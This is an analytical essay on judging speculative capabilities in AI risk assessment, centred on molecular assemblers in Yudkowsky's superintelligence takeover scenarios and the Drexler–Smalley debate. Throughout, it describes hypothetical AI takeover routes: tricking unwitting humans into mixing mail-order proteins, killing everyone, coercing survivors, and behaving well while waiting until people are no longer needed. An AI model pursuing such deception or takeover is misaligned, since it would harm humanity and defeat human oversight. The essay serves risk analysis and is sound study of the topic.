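# Judging hypothetical superintelligence capabilities in risk analysis: the case of molecular assembly

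## Molecular assemblers and the superintelligence scenarios that use them

A molecular assembler is a hypothetical machine that builds things, possibly including more assemblers, by putting molecules into chosen positions. Nobody has made one, but engineers and futurists have discussed the idea since the 1980s, at first as a way of manufacturing. Since the 2000s, some writers on artificial intelligence have also used it to explain how a very capable AI could overpower humanity without starting with an army or factories. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether such a machine belongs in a serious analysis. Their disagreement is partly about chemistry and partly about how an analyst should treat technology that exists only in theory.

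### Superintelligence and risk analysis

The AI in these arguments is a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far outperforms humans, including large groups of experts, at virtually all cognitive tasks. A chess program does not qualify, since it beats everyone at only one task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes superintelligence similarly, as a system more cognitively capable than large organisations of people. It adds that such a system need not be omnipotent and might not be able to, for example, cure ageing, upload human brains or reshape matter at will with nanobots.

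Recent progress in AI does not settle whether a superintelligence could build a molecular assembler. Genewein and colleagues list, among AI's achievements, a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These achievements took thinking and writing, but an assembler would have to be physically built, and the definition of superintelligence leaves open how much thinking alone would help anyone do that.

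A risk analysis is a way of choosing what to do when nobody knows what will happen. The analyst lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each thing is, and compares the actions that would change those figures. For example, a harbour town might face a 1 in 100 chance each year of a flood that would do $300 million of damage, which is an expected loss of $3 million a year (these numbers are invented). A sea wall that costs $1 million a year and stops two floods in three would save $2 million a year on average, so the town should build it, even though most decades will pass without a flood. If the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, the wall would save only $200,000 a year, and the town should spend its money elsewhere.

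In a risk analysis, a scenario is one specific sequence of events leading from the present to the harm, such as a storm arriving at high tide while the pumps are out of order. Spelling out the sequence lets people check each step and ask what would block it.

The town has to predict, because its choice depends on whether the probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. Some scholars would still like planners to do without prediction. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributes that view to Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who wrote about the social effects of nanotechnology. He concedes that technology forecasts are notoriously unreliable but thinks it misguided to give them up altogether.

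### How an assembler would work

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use LEGO bricks to explain the assembler in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of bricks hard and seeing what sticks together. A chemist picks the ingredients, temperature and pressure, and huge numbers of molecules collide at random until enough have reacted. Industry makes plastics, steels and ceramics this way, without steering individual molecules.

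The ribosome, the part of a living cell that makes proteins, reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids into a chain in the order the strand specifies. The chain then folds into a working shape. Amino acids are ready-made molecules of roughly ten to twenty-five atoms. The ribosome is precise, but it works with only about twenty kinds of amino acid and can only string them in a line. It makes only protein, though some proteins help form other materials, such as bone and wood.

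A molecular assembler would build by mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules instead of letting them collide at random. In the simplest version, a tiny arm picks up a reactive fragment of a few atoms on its tip, carries it to a chosen spot on the workpiece, and presses until a bond forms. The arm then leaves the fragment behind and goes back for another. The tip has to grip the fragment firmly enough to carry it but weakly enough to let go, which is difficult because the grip is itself a chemical bond. The larger goal is atomically precise manufacturing, which means making large products with every atom in a planned position.

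Self-copying comes up so often because a single assembler would work too slowly to make a useful amount of material. Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to develop the idea, analysed arms that would perform more than a million operations a second. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so an arm placing one atom per operation, at a million operations a second, would need 5 × 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 1.6 billion years, to build a gram of material. Assemblers would therefore be useful only in vast numbers, and the obvious way to get that many is to have them build each other.

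Yudkowsky and Soares interpret Drexler's work as allowing tiny factories that double in number every hour. If the first machine weighed a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium (a weight invented for illustration), sixty doublings would produce about 10¹⁸ machines in two and a half days, with a total weight of a little over a tonne. Algae, which already copy themselves using sunlight, mostly double every ten to twenty hours, so sixty doublings would take them 25 to 50 days. Both calculations assume unlimited raw material, energy and space, which no real population has for long.

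### Feynman, Drexler and grey goo

Histories of the idea usually begin with the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". Feynman calculated how small people could make things before the laws of physics got in the way. If each bit of information takes a hundred atoms, then all the books ever written, about 10¹⁵ bits by his count, fit into a speck one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He knew a hundred atoms was enough because DNA uses about fifty per bit. Computer memory has since become much denser, but it has not reached the density he described. By the figures in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a two-terabyte memory card holds one fifty-seventh of Feynman's total, in a storage element with roughly a hundred times the volume of his speck.

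Drexler turned miniaturisation into a proposal for manufacturing. His *Engines of Creation* (1986), written for general readers, described assemblers and expected engineers to reach them through custom-designed proteins. *Nanosystems* (1992) made the technical case for them. Its designs include computers made of sliding diamond rods. Drexler chose these because he could analyse them more easily than electronic computers, though he did not think they were the best possible. This method, called exploratory engineering, uses known physics to work out what a technology that cannot yet be built could do. It estimates performance but does not settle how to build the first machine. Other scientists, most famously the chemist Richard Smalley, disputed the designs.

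*Engines of Creation* also introduced the public to the fear of "grey goo", in which self-copying machines escape control and convert the living world into more of themselves. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, later calculated that micrometre-sized machines running on sunlight and air could consume the biosphere in less than three days. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a middling figure, because Freitas combined some assumptions that slow the machines down with others that do not. They would not be surprised if the true limit were three hours or thirty days, a 240-fold range that is normal for calculations about machines nobody can test.

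In the grey goo story, people build molecular assemblers and then lose control of them, whereas the AI scenarios start in a world without assemblers, so the AI has to invent them.

### Yudkowsky's scenario and its versions

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, set out an early version of the scenario in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). The chapter imagines a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one, so that a year of thought takes 31 seconds. Human hands and ordinary machines would seem almost motionless to such a mind, and Yudkowsky reasoned that it would look for the shortest path to faster tools. In his example, the AI learns to predict how proteins fold, orders custom molecules from commercial laboratories, and gets a person to mix them.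 The mixture forms a crude device that takes instructions from outside, and that device builds better ones until the AI has full molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky guessed that the whole sequence would take about a week, which is some 19,000 years of thinking at a millionfold speed-up.

He hedged this heavily, describing the path as merely something he had thought of and allowing that a smarter mind would find a better one. He also warned about the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a story more believable as it gains detail, even though each added detail can only lower the chance that the whole story comes true.

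The best-known version dates from 2022, when Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect disaster from AI. The outline is the same: internet access, proteins ordered by mail, a human helper who doesn't know who the client is, and a first tiny factory that builds the final machines. These machines, which he called "diamondoid bacteria", would draw power from sunlight and raw material from the air, copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at about the same moment. Yudkowsky presented this as a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much. The useful objection is therefore that even this much might be out of reach, because the argument still holds if a real superintelligence would choose another method.

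Yudkowsky also pointed out that critics of the earlier version had doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program, then did so with high accuracy. This is a fair point about one step, but predicting the shape of a given protein is still a good deal easier than designing a set of new proteins that work together as a factory.

The wording continued to change. In a March 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI could use mail-order proteins to build "artificial life forms" or go straight to "postbiological molecular manufacturing". The artificial life forms would not have to be made of diamond and might be modified organisms.

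The word "diamondoid" also caused confusion because it has two meanings. To chemists, diamondoids are a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, the smallest of which is adamantane. Assembler proponents use the word for any very strong and stiff nanoscale material, including carbon nanotubes and even sapphire, which contains no carbon. Yudkowsky appears to have coined "diamondoid bacteria" around 2021, and a reader who searched the scientific literature for the phrase would have found nothing.

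In 2023, after criticism on this point, Yudkowsky said he had mostly shifted to "covalently bonded" bacteria, a change of label that left the proposed machine much the same. Covalent bonds are strong links in which atoms share electrons. Critics with training in physics and chemistry objected that ordinary bacteria are full of them, since they hold together the chain of every protein. Yudkowsky meant a narrower contrast. A folded protein or a cell membrane keeps its shape mostly through much weaker forces, whereas the imagined machines would have strong bonds running all the way through, as diamond does.

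*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells its takeover story without assemblers. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, by the same authors, gives as a best guess that a superintelligence could work out the technology, and describes the problem as mostly one of thought, with a fairly short period of experiment and testing. Much of the argument over the assembler scenario is about whether this guess is a good one.

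### The case for and against counting unbuilt technology

An analyst in 1930 who counted only technology that somebody had already built would have excluded nuclear weapons, which the United States used in war fifteen years later. The analyst could not even have described how they work, because physicists discovered the neutron in 1932 and nuclear fission in 1938. The physicist Frank Wilczek writes in Bostrom and Cirkovic's edited collection that nuclear weapons exploit instabilities that nobody suspected five decades before their design.

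If the analyst counted everything that known physics does not forbid, hardly any proposed technology would be excluded. Uploaded minds would qualify, and so would shells built around stars to capture their light. The analyst could reach any conclusion by picking a technology to suit it, and no laboratory result would count against the choice.

Defenders of the assembler scenario argue that engineers need only one route that works. Many failed designs for flying machines did not show that flight was impossible, and anyone in 1600 who judged by the workshops of the time would have dismissed aircraft and cars. Sceptics reply that someone in 1600 who predicted those inventions were more than a century away would have been right, and that many physically possible ideas proved too expensive or impractical to use. The timing objection matters most here, because an assembler can help an AI overpower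 humanity only if the AI gets one before the conflict is decided, so the two sides could agree that assemblers are possible and still disagree about the scenario.

An assessor can judge such a scenario in stages. The first is to determine whether the assembler is a necessary assumption, one without which the scenario's conclusion no longer follows. The assessor then checks the assembler against physics and against what laboratories have built, and estimates how long an advanced AI would need to develop it, given bottlenecks such as experiments or construction jobs, which more thinking cannot speed up by much. Next, the assessor limits what the argument may assume about the AI and assigns the scenario a probability, allowing for model uncertainty, the chance that the reasoning behind the probability is wrong. Only then can the assessor decide which uses the scenario is fit for.

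## Find out what the capability does in the argument

A technology may appear in a risk scenario because the conclusion depends on it, or only because the writer needed an example. An assessor who doesn't know which could spend months on the chemistry of molecular assemblers and learn nothing that changes the assessment. The easiest way to find out is a substitution test, in which the assessor writes the scenario as a chain of claims, marks each claim that uses the technology, replaces the technology with something weaker, and checks whether the conclusion still follows.

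Suppose someone warns the harbour town that a foreign agent will disable its pumps during a storm and flood it. If the pumps also break down by themselves every few winters, the assessor can replace the agent in the argument with a worn bearing and the town still floods, so councillors who think spies are far-fetched should still worry. If the pumps have so many backups that only a deliberate attack could stop them all, the argument depends on the agent, and the council should find out whether there is one. Often the result is in between, and the town would still flood without the agent, but more slowly or with a day's warning.

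### The two jobs of the assembler

Yudkowsky's 2022 list offers the assembler as an illustration of a broader claim. He holds that a capable enough AI, with a reasonable connection to the outside world, would not find it hard to gain "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". As a chain, his scenario goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence whose goals give it a reason to remove humanity.
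2. The AI can influence the outside world, for instance through the internet.
3. It obtains molecular assemblers before anyone notices and stops it.
4. It keeps control of the first machines while they build better ones.
5. The machines kill or overpower people before they can respond.
6. The machines supply the AI with electricity, computers and whatever else it needs to carry on.
7. The AI has therefore won, permanently and without warning.

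Step 4 is easy to miss. One critic pointed out that a microscopic machine cannot hold a superintelligence, so the AI has to steer it from outside, and asked whether the unwitting helper was supposed to connect the beaker to the internet. Yudkowsky's older versions of the scenario do cover this, and in one of them the first device is controlled by sound. Steering the machine is still a separate step that could fail.

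The assembler has two different jobs in steps 5 and 6, defeating people and replacing the human-run industry that keeps the AI's computers working. Readers easily miss the second job because the story seems to be over once everyone is dead.

An article on this gap from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone in something like today's world would probably be killing itself too. Its computers need electricity, and people run the power plants and make and replace the grid's parts. The chips that run large AI systems last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with a few key firms at each stage, scattered around the world. Much of the know-how exists only in the minds of engineers who learned it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations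 have found it hard to copy.

To see what deadline this sets, suppose an AI runs on a million chips that each last six years, with their ages spread evenly (the million and the even spread are invented). Without replacements, half the chips would fail within three years and all of them within six. If idle chips do not age, the AI could last about thirty years by running a tenth of them at a time, though it would have only a tenth of the hardware to think with. A reader commenting under the article complains that it overlooks partial fixes like this because its author never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side. But rationing chips would not keep the grid running, and the grid would probably fail long before the chips did.

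AI Impacts also answers several objections. An AI might work out how to run everything, but it would be risking its future on those skills unless it had tested them. Robots with hands as good as human ones would help less than one might think, since most people already have such hands and cannot run a chip plant. The AI could practise beforehand, but people could notice, because it is much easier to tell that an AI is making semiconductors than that it is lying about its goals.

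This last reply is the weakest, because people might have asked the AI to make the semiconductors. A company with an AI that could run a chip plant cheaply would want it to, and nobody would see the plant as a warning sign. AI Impacts considers a related case, in which people ask an AI to show that it can rebuild itself, and calls the request obviously dangerous.

The argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, as AI Impacts acknowledges. An AI that did not care about its future might not mind dying with its victims, although it would also have less reason to take over the world.

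Assemblers would remove all these difficulties. A machine that runs on sunlight, copies itself using material from the air and can be told to build computers needs no power grid, supply chain or engineers. That explains why Yudkowsky uses it in his argument, and it also means a weaker substitute would have to replace much of what the grid, supply chain and engineers provide.

### Trying weaker substitutes

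A pandemic is the substitute for the assembler that people suggest most readily. In an online exchange about explaining AI risk, one participant told Yudkowsky that his talk of very strong microscopic machines put listeners off, and that engineered pandemics would make the point without going as far beyond existing biology. Yudkowsky replied that a pandemic could not replace the assembler in his argument, because it only kills people, and a superintelligence needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers switched on. His minimal example was algae repurposed to build enough computing hardware to keep the AI running afterwards. He also worried that listeners would imagine a film plot in which the heroes beat the pandemic and then hunt down the AI's hideout.

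Others in the exchange accepted that a pandemic would accomplish half of what the AI needed and looked for another way to accomplish the rest. One suggested a coerced workforce. The AI would spare a small group of people who seemed unlikely to cause trouble and make their survival depend on obeying it. They would maintain the hardware and start building a new industry. The person who proposed this had tried it on fewer than ten listeners and thought it sounded less like science fiction than Drexler's machines. Their reaction is some evidence of how persuasive the plan is, but not of whether it would work. AI Impacts considers a similar idea and finds it possible but difficult, because the AI would need cooperation from all the people with the relevant skills, who live in many countries and may want very different things. Winning over a few hand-picked people would be much easier.

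Another participant suggested that an AI somewhat better at planning than current ones could use ordinary robots. The participant argued that much of the world economy exists to feed, house, transport and entertain people, so the AI could let that part stop and keep only what it uses itself. Yudkowsky replied that a moderately intelligent AI could not rebuild a collapsed economy with existing robots, although one well-directed algae cell could. When the participant pressed him, he added that he would expect a superintelligence to manage it with existing robots.

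The result of the test depends on how capable the AI is. By Yudkowsky's own account, an AI that is only moderately intelligent needs assemblers, or something close to them, before it can safely kill everyone. A superintelligence could use robots instead, so the assembler is one of several options. But replacing assemblers with robots does not make the scenario any better supported. It shifts the doubt from the assembler to the AI, since nobody has seen a superintelligence rebuild an economy with today's robots.

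The AI could also wait, behaving well and making itself useful while people build the automated factories, power supplies and data centres that they want for their own reasons. One sceptic thought this delay would protect humanity, because other AIs would appear in the meantime and some of them would have reasons to keep people alive. Someone replied that an AI which cooperates only because it needs people will keep checking whether it still needs them. The sceptic's point has some force if the AIs have conflicting goals and can act on them. Chemistry can't settle whether they would, because that depends on how AI develops.

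### Which conclusion needs the assembler

An AI that waited for automated factories could still end up in permanent control, but people would have years to see the factories being built. One participant in a related discussion argued that easy nanotechnology is central to the scenario where everyone dies without warning or any sign of preparation. Without easy nanotechnology, the AI would need its own global supply chains, which are hard to hide.

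An argument may therefore need to assume a technology to reach one conclusion but not another. A government deciding whether it can rely on warning signs, such as AI-run chip plants outside human control, has to form a view on assemblers. If it only wants to know whether AI could displace humanity over several decades, it can probably leave them out.

Yudkowsky has often said that his case does not rest on nanotechnology, but one critic replied that every example he gives when pressed involves it. His 2025 book with Soares is a better answer to this objection than his assurances were, because its takeover story deliberately leaves out assemblers. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, the two write that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical" to the book's argument, since humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no technology allowed an immediate win.

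Telling the story without the technology is the right way to show that the argument doesn't need it, but the assessor still has to check that the new story includes a way to defeat people and a way to keep the computers running afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares still consider it most likely that a superintelligence would find some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology, after which humanity "just loses". An assessor who rejects that prediction should expect a slower and less certain takeover than they do, even if the book's story holds up.

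Drexler has more reason than anyone to insist on the importance of molecular manufacturing, but he too has set it aside. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, a 2024 article in his newsletter, he tells readers that for present purposes they can largely disregard the prospects he describes, because he expects more mundane advances in robotics, production capacity and research automation to have broadly similar implications for policy. He does not doubt the technology. His main claim is that AI has removed the difficulty of designing proteins, which had held the technology up for forty years, although he thinks the chain of developments still to come is long.

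Drexler's remark applies only partly to the takeover debate. He is writing about how policy should respond when people can design and build far more than they can now, and better robots would bring that about much as assemblers would. He is not asking whether an AI could kill everyone in an afternoon and survive, and robots are a much worse substitute for assemblers in that scenario.

The substitution test also works on links in an argument that have nothing to do with molecules. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) replaces a hostile artificial superintelligence (ASI) with one that never rebels and does whatever its users ask. Some users will want to dominate other people, and a few groups in the past have tried to bring about the end of the world. Nielsen argues that the danger remains, since it comes from the power the machine gives to whoever uses it. He thinks the usual focus on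 rebellion has done real damage, because people who find a rogue AI implausible then dismiss the whole risk.

Nielsen's version doesn't need assemblers to replace human industry, because a group that wants to die along with everyone else has no use for industry afterwards. It assumes instead that there is some cheap and extremely destructive technology, which he calls a recipe for ruin. He says nobody yet knows of one, though he thinks there are plausible candidates. Switching from Yudkowsky's argument to Nielsen's therefore replaces the assumption about assemblers with another assumption about unbuilt technology.

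### When one mechanism fails

If the assessor later concludes that assemblers are out of reach, how far should the estimate of the overall danger fall? In 2023, commenters argued about this using a story about a ship.

One commenter told a story in which Alice repeats ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers are going to explode. Bob, an expert on steel and thermodynamics, explains why the boilers are fine. Alice answers that the ship will sink anyway, because it is going to hit a sandbar. The commenter granted that Alice could still be right, but thought that people should now believe her somewhat less, especially if she leads a group that exists to warn about the ship.

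A defender of Yudkowsky's position objected that the story misstates the original warning. Alice's real fear is sabotage. People keep asking her how anyone could sabotage a ship, and exploding the boilers is one possible answer. She has other reasons to believe there is a saboteur, and Bob has not addressed them.

The critic replied with a longer list. If the people who fear the saboteur listed the ten clearest ways he could sink the ship, and all ten turned out to be impossible, it would be strange not to worry less. But if ruling out all ten lowers the estimated risk, ruling out at least one of them must have lowered it, and ordinarily each would lower it somewhat.

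The critic's logic is sound, but the defender could accept it and still insist that the share is tiny. The size of the share depends partly on why Alice mentioned boilers. Yudkowsky has explained that he uses nanotechnology as his example because others had already analysed it in detail. He meant it as a lower bound, so its failure would be weaker evidence against the other options than the failure of the AI's best plan would be. But his explanation also supports the critic, because if the most thoroughly analysed route fails, the routes that people have sketched in a sentence or two probably contain problems that nobody has looked for.

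### Adding up alternative routes

Some invented numbers make the size of the drop easier to see. Say a hostile superintelligence has three ways to win: assemblers, with a probability of 0.3, robots, with 0.2, and a coerced workforce, with 0.1. Say also that the routes are independent, meaning that the success or failure of one tells us nothing about the others. Adding the three to get 0.6 would be a mistake, because it counts the cases in which two routes work twice. Instead, multiply the chances that each route fails:

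0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504

The probability that at least one route works is therefore 0.496, or about 0.50. Without assemblers, the chance that the other two routes both fail is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the chance that at least one works is 0.28. This is a drop of more than two-fifths, but 0.28 is still far too large to ignore. Removing the coerced workforce instead would lower the estimate only from 0.50 to 0.44.

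The longer the list of routes, the less each one matters. If ten independent routes each have a 0.1 probability of working, the probability that at least one works is 0.65, and removing a route lowers it only to 0.61. Alice's defender presumably has something like this in mind. But thirty such routes give 0.96, and a few imaginative people could list thirty in an afternoon. Brainstorming shouldn't be enough to reach near-certainty, and it is enough here only because the calculation wrongly assumes that the routes are independent.

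Real routes usually share premises. All three in the example need the AI to get complicated physical work right with little practice, whether it directs molecules, robots or frightened technicians. Give that shared premise a probability of 0.5. If it is false, no route works. If it is true, the routes work independently with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Each route has the same overall probability as before, since half of 0.6 is 0.3 and so on, but the chance that at least one works is now

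0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.40

instead of 0.50. Nor can any number of further routes that rely on the same premise push the total above 0.5.

With a shared premise, it also matters why the assembler failed:

- It may fail for a reason of its own, such as some awkward fact about diamond surfaces that has no bearing on robots. The premise keeps its probability of 0.5, and the other two routes give 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.26, close to the earlier 0.28.
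- It may fail because the premise is false, and the AI cannot get complicated physical work right without long practice. The other routes then fail as well, and the total is zero.
- The assessor may learn only that assemblers do not work, without learning why. That counts as some evidence against the premise. Assemblers had a 0.7 chance of failing, and only 0.2 of this (0.5 × 0.4) came from cases in which the premise was true. The premise therefore drops from 0.5 to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, and the other two routes together fall to about 0.15.

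Similarly, good steel on the ship prevents a boiler explosion but doesn't stop a saboteur from steering onto a sandbar, while a guard who keeps every saboteur off the ship prevents both. An assessor who rules out the assembler should therefore record the reason next to the new number, because the reason determines how many other entries have to change.

Soares has acknowledged a similar limit on his forecast, which runs in the opposite direction. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 90% because he thinks many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. He grants that these are correlated, mostly through how competently humanity behaves. Listing more obstacles therefore cannot lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence.

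The assessor also has to decide what counts as a route to the outcome being assessed. Five independent ways of defeating people, each with a 0.2 chance of success, give a 0.67 chance that at least one succeeds. If none of them includes a way to run the power plants afterwards, 0.67 cannot be the probability of a lasting AI takeover, because the AI would not last. It could still be the probability of a catastrophe caused by people who do not expect to survive it or by an AI that does not care whether it survives.

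## Check whether physics allows the capability

If the conclusion depends on molecular assemblers, the assessor has to find out whether such machines could exist. Nobody has one to test, so most of the evidence comes from calculations, most of which follow the method Drexler called exploratory engineering.

### How exploratory engineering argues

An exploratory engineer, like Drexler with his diamond-rod computers, picks a design that is simple enough to analyse rather than the best possible one, relies on well-tested physics, and assumes unfavourable values for uncertain quantities. If the design still works on paper, the engineer claims its performance as a lower bound on what a real machine could do. The economist Robin Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes Drexler describing the method as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law".

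Heat is a good test of the method. At room temperature all molecules shake, and a common objection to assemblers is that their arms would shake too much to put anything in the right place. In the Foresight Institute's *nanotechnology debate round 1 to merkle over moskovits*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle answers this objection by pointing to the analysis in *Nanosystems*. The basic calculation is short. An arm behaves roughly like a spring, and a spring of stiffness k at temperature T typically strays from its resting position by

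√(k_B T / k)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature k_B T is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre (a value picked for illustration) would stray by about 0.02 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond sit 0.15 nanometres apart, so the arm would nearly always reach the right one. With a hundredth of the stiffness it would stray by 0.2 nanometres and often reach the wrong one. Heat therefore rules out a floppy arm but not a stiff one, which is a large part of the reason Drexler designs in diamond-like materials.

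*Nanosystems* has sixteen chapters. The early ones cover the physics of vibration, errors and energy loss, and later ones move from bearings and gears to mechanical computers and whole factories. Judging by the contents list in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, only the last two chapters cover how to develop such machines from existing technology. One of the gears has about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as a haemoglobin molecule.

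Drexler's figure of a million operations a second assumes that the tip of the arm moves at one centimetre per second and travels about ten nanometres per operation, according to *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). Dividing the speed by the distance gives a million operations a second. Freitas thinks the tip might move up to a hundred times faster, but the machine would then run hotter and make more mistakes.

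Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, that he had meant *Nanosystems* to be more conservative than *Engines of Creation*, arguing that a narrower range of machines was feasible in principle. Later designs, which also exist only on paper, suggest that he did leave room for improvement. His rough sketch of a manipulator arm needed millions of atoms, and according to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* someone later drew one atom by atom with 2,596. A later analysis of computing by Drexler and Merkle also lowered the estimated waste heat per operation by a factor of 10,000, though with less cautious assumptions.

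Conservative estimates protect the argument only against errors in those estimates. A machine with wide margins still fails if its design omits a necessary part or an unforeseen side reaction stops it from working.

Freitas's artificial red blood cell shows both the strengths and the gaps of this method. *Species Respirocytes* (Freitas, 2000) specifies a sphere one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, with 18 billion structural atoms, that stores oxygen under pressure and pumps it out where the body needs it. Freitas judged that a flawless diamond or corundum vessel of this size would hold 100,000 atmospheres, but he set the design pressure at only 1,000. Even so, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit volume as a natural red cell. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that a person with such cells could hold their breath for about four hours.

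Freitas also worked out how the cell could power itself from glucose in the blood, and whether it would sink out of suspension. His pressure calculation has a large safety margin, since the shell could be fifty times weaker than he assumed and still not burst. His argument that the body would tolerate the cell's diamond surface has no such margin. He based it on the body's tolerance of diamond-like coatings on some medical devices, but the cell would also have pumps and sensors in its surface.

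Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the exact design would have a problem somewhere. They use the design to show how far natural blood is from the physical limit, and it supports that conclusion fairly well.

### The argument from biology

Living things show that physics allows self-copying machines built from molecular parts, and this evidence needs no safety margin because these machines already exist. Microscopic algae run on sunlight and copy themselves. Inside cells, a protein called kinesin carries cargo along fibres at up to 200 steps a second, and ATP synthase, which makes the cell's fuel, has a spinning rotor.

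Proponents then argue that engineers could do much better than evolution. Evolution mostly reaches designs through a series of small changes, each of which has to help, or at least not hurt, when it appears. If a useful structure needed five genes at once, and each were present in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 would have all five. Yudkowsky and Soares count only three times that freely rotating wheels have evolved, all at the scale of molecules, although engineers make them easily. They conclude that a design's absence from nature is weak evidence that it wouldn't work.

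This is true, but an assessor cannot tell from it whether a self-copying machine made of diamond is something evolution missed or something that doesn't work.

The case for diamond depends on the strength of chemical bonds. Yudkowsky often says that static cling holds proteins together. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* puts the energy of a bond between two carbon atoms at about 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. It puts the forces that fold a protein into shape at least ten times weaker, and perhaps hundreds of times weaker.

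Critics objected that covalent bonds run along every protein chain, and one of them, a physicist who writes about AI risk, pointed out that in hair and horn these bonds also link one chain to the next. A chemist who checked the criticism added that weak bonds add up. The energy of a carbon–carbon bond is about half an attojoule, or 300 kilojoules per mole, and that of a typical hydrogen bond is about 10 kilojoules per mole. On this crude count, thirty hydrogen bonds hold as well as one carbon–carbon bond. A long enough strand pulled from a piece of collagen would snap before it slid free.

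Yudkowsky replied that a structure fails at its weakest joint, so steel beams fastened with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. He conceded that the individual bonds in bone are about as strong as those in diamond, and that bone is weaker mainly because its crystals are irregular and full of fault lines. The physicist agreed that a solid with covalent bonds in every direction would survive heat that makes proteins unfold, and by the end the two disagreed more about wording than about chemistry.

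The physicist's more serious point was that strength is not always an advantage. Diamond is much harder than wood but shatters more easily. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular reaction, holds its target through weak forces, changes shape around it, and releases the product. A diamond tool has to hold its cargo with a covalent bond and then break that bond to let go. Strong bonds therefore improve an assembler's arm but may make the part that grips and releases the cargo work less well.

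The physicist Richard Jones draws a similar line. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he says he thinks people will be able to make working machines out of single molecules, because cells are full of them. *NanoDebate* (2005) argues that biology proves radical nanotechnology is possible, but not that Drexler's version is. The machines in cells are made of floppy materials in a liquid that constantly knocks them about, while Drexler's designs are for stiff machines that work despite the shaking. Cells therefore prove only that the floppy kind is possible. To judge the stiff kind, the assessor has to go back to the calculations, and the best-known attack on those came from Richard Smalley.

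### The Drexler–Smalley debate

Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes (cage-shaped molecules of carbon), wrote about self-copying nanorobots in 2001. The line under the title of Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* asks how soon they will arrive and answers "never". He gave two reasons:

- **Fat fingers.** A chemical reaction involves the neighbours of the atoms that bond as well as the atoms themselves, all within a region about a nanometre wide. To control the reaction, Smalley argued, an assembler would need a finger for each of them. Fingers consist of atoms too, so they would not all fit.
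- **Sticky fingers.** A finger that can pick up an atom does so by bonding to it, so it will often fail to let go in the right spot.

Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. The atoms in a molecule already hold on to each other, so the machine only has to position the whole molecule. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Freitas and Merkle, suggests making pieces of 10 to 100 atoms by ordinary chemistry and having the machine fit them together, much as a ribosome fits amino acids together. The ribosome answers Smalley's first objection well because it builds to an exact plan without any fingers. Drexler and his colleagues accepted that stickiness would be a problem for some reactions but denied that it would be for all of them. That refutes a claim of impossibility, but someone still has to find the reactions that work.

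In December 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between the two men in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley was pleased that Drexler agreed about the fingers, and asked what the assembler would use instead. If it used enzymes, he asked where they would come from and how the machine would replace damaged ones. He wrote that enzymes also work only in water, so they cannot build anything that water would destroy. He gave silicon, steel, copper and aluminium as examples of what biology cannot make. If the assembler used enzyme-like chemistry without water, it would depend on a whole field of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it.

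Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would carry molecules to computer-controlled positioning devices, which would press the right parts together in a dry environment. Keeping molecules apart until they were meant to react would prevent most unwanted reactions, and with well-chosen molecules the machine could carry out about a million steps a second, as reliably as the switching operations in a computer. He pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, and that his machines would add control over position to such methods.

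Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pressing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want, because the atoms must follow one particular path out of many. He thought a mechanical arm could reliably perform only "a very, very short list" of reactions. To do better, he argued, the arm would need something like an enzyme at its tip, and the enzyme would need a liquid to work in. He took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as implicit agreement.

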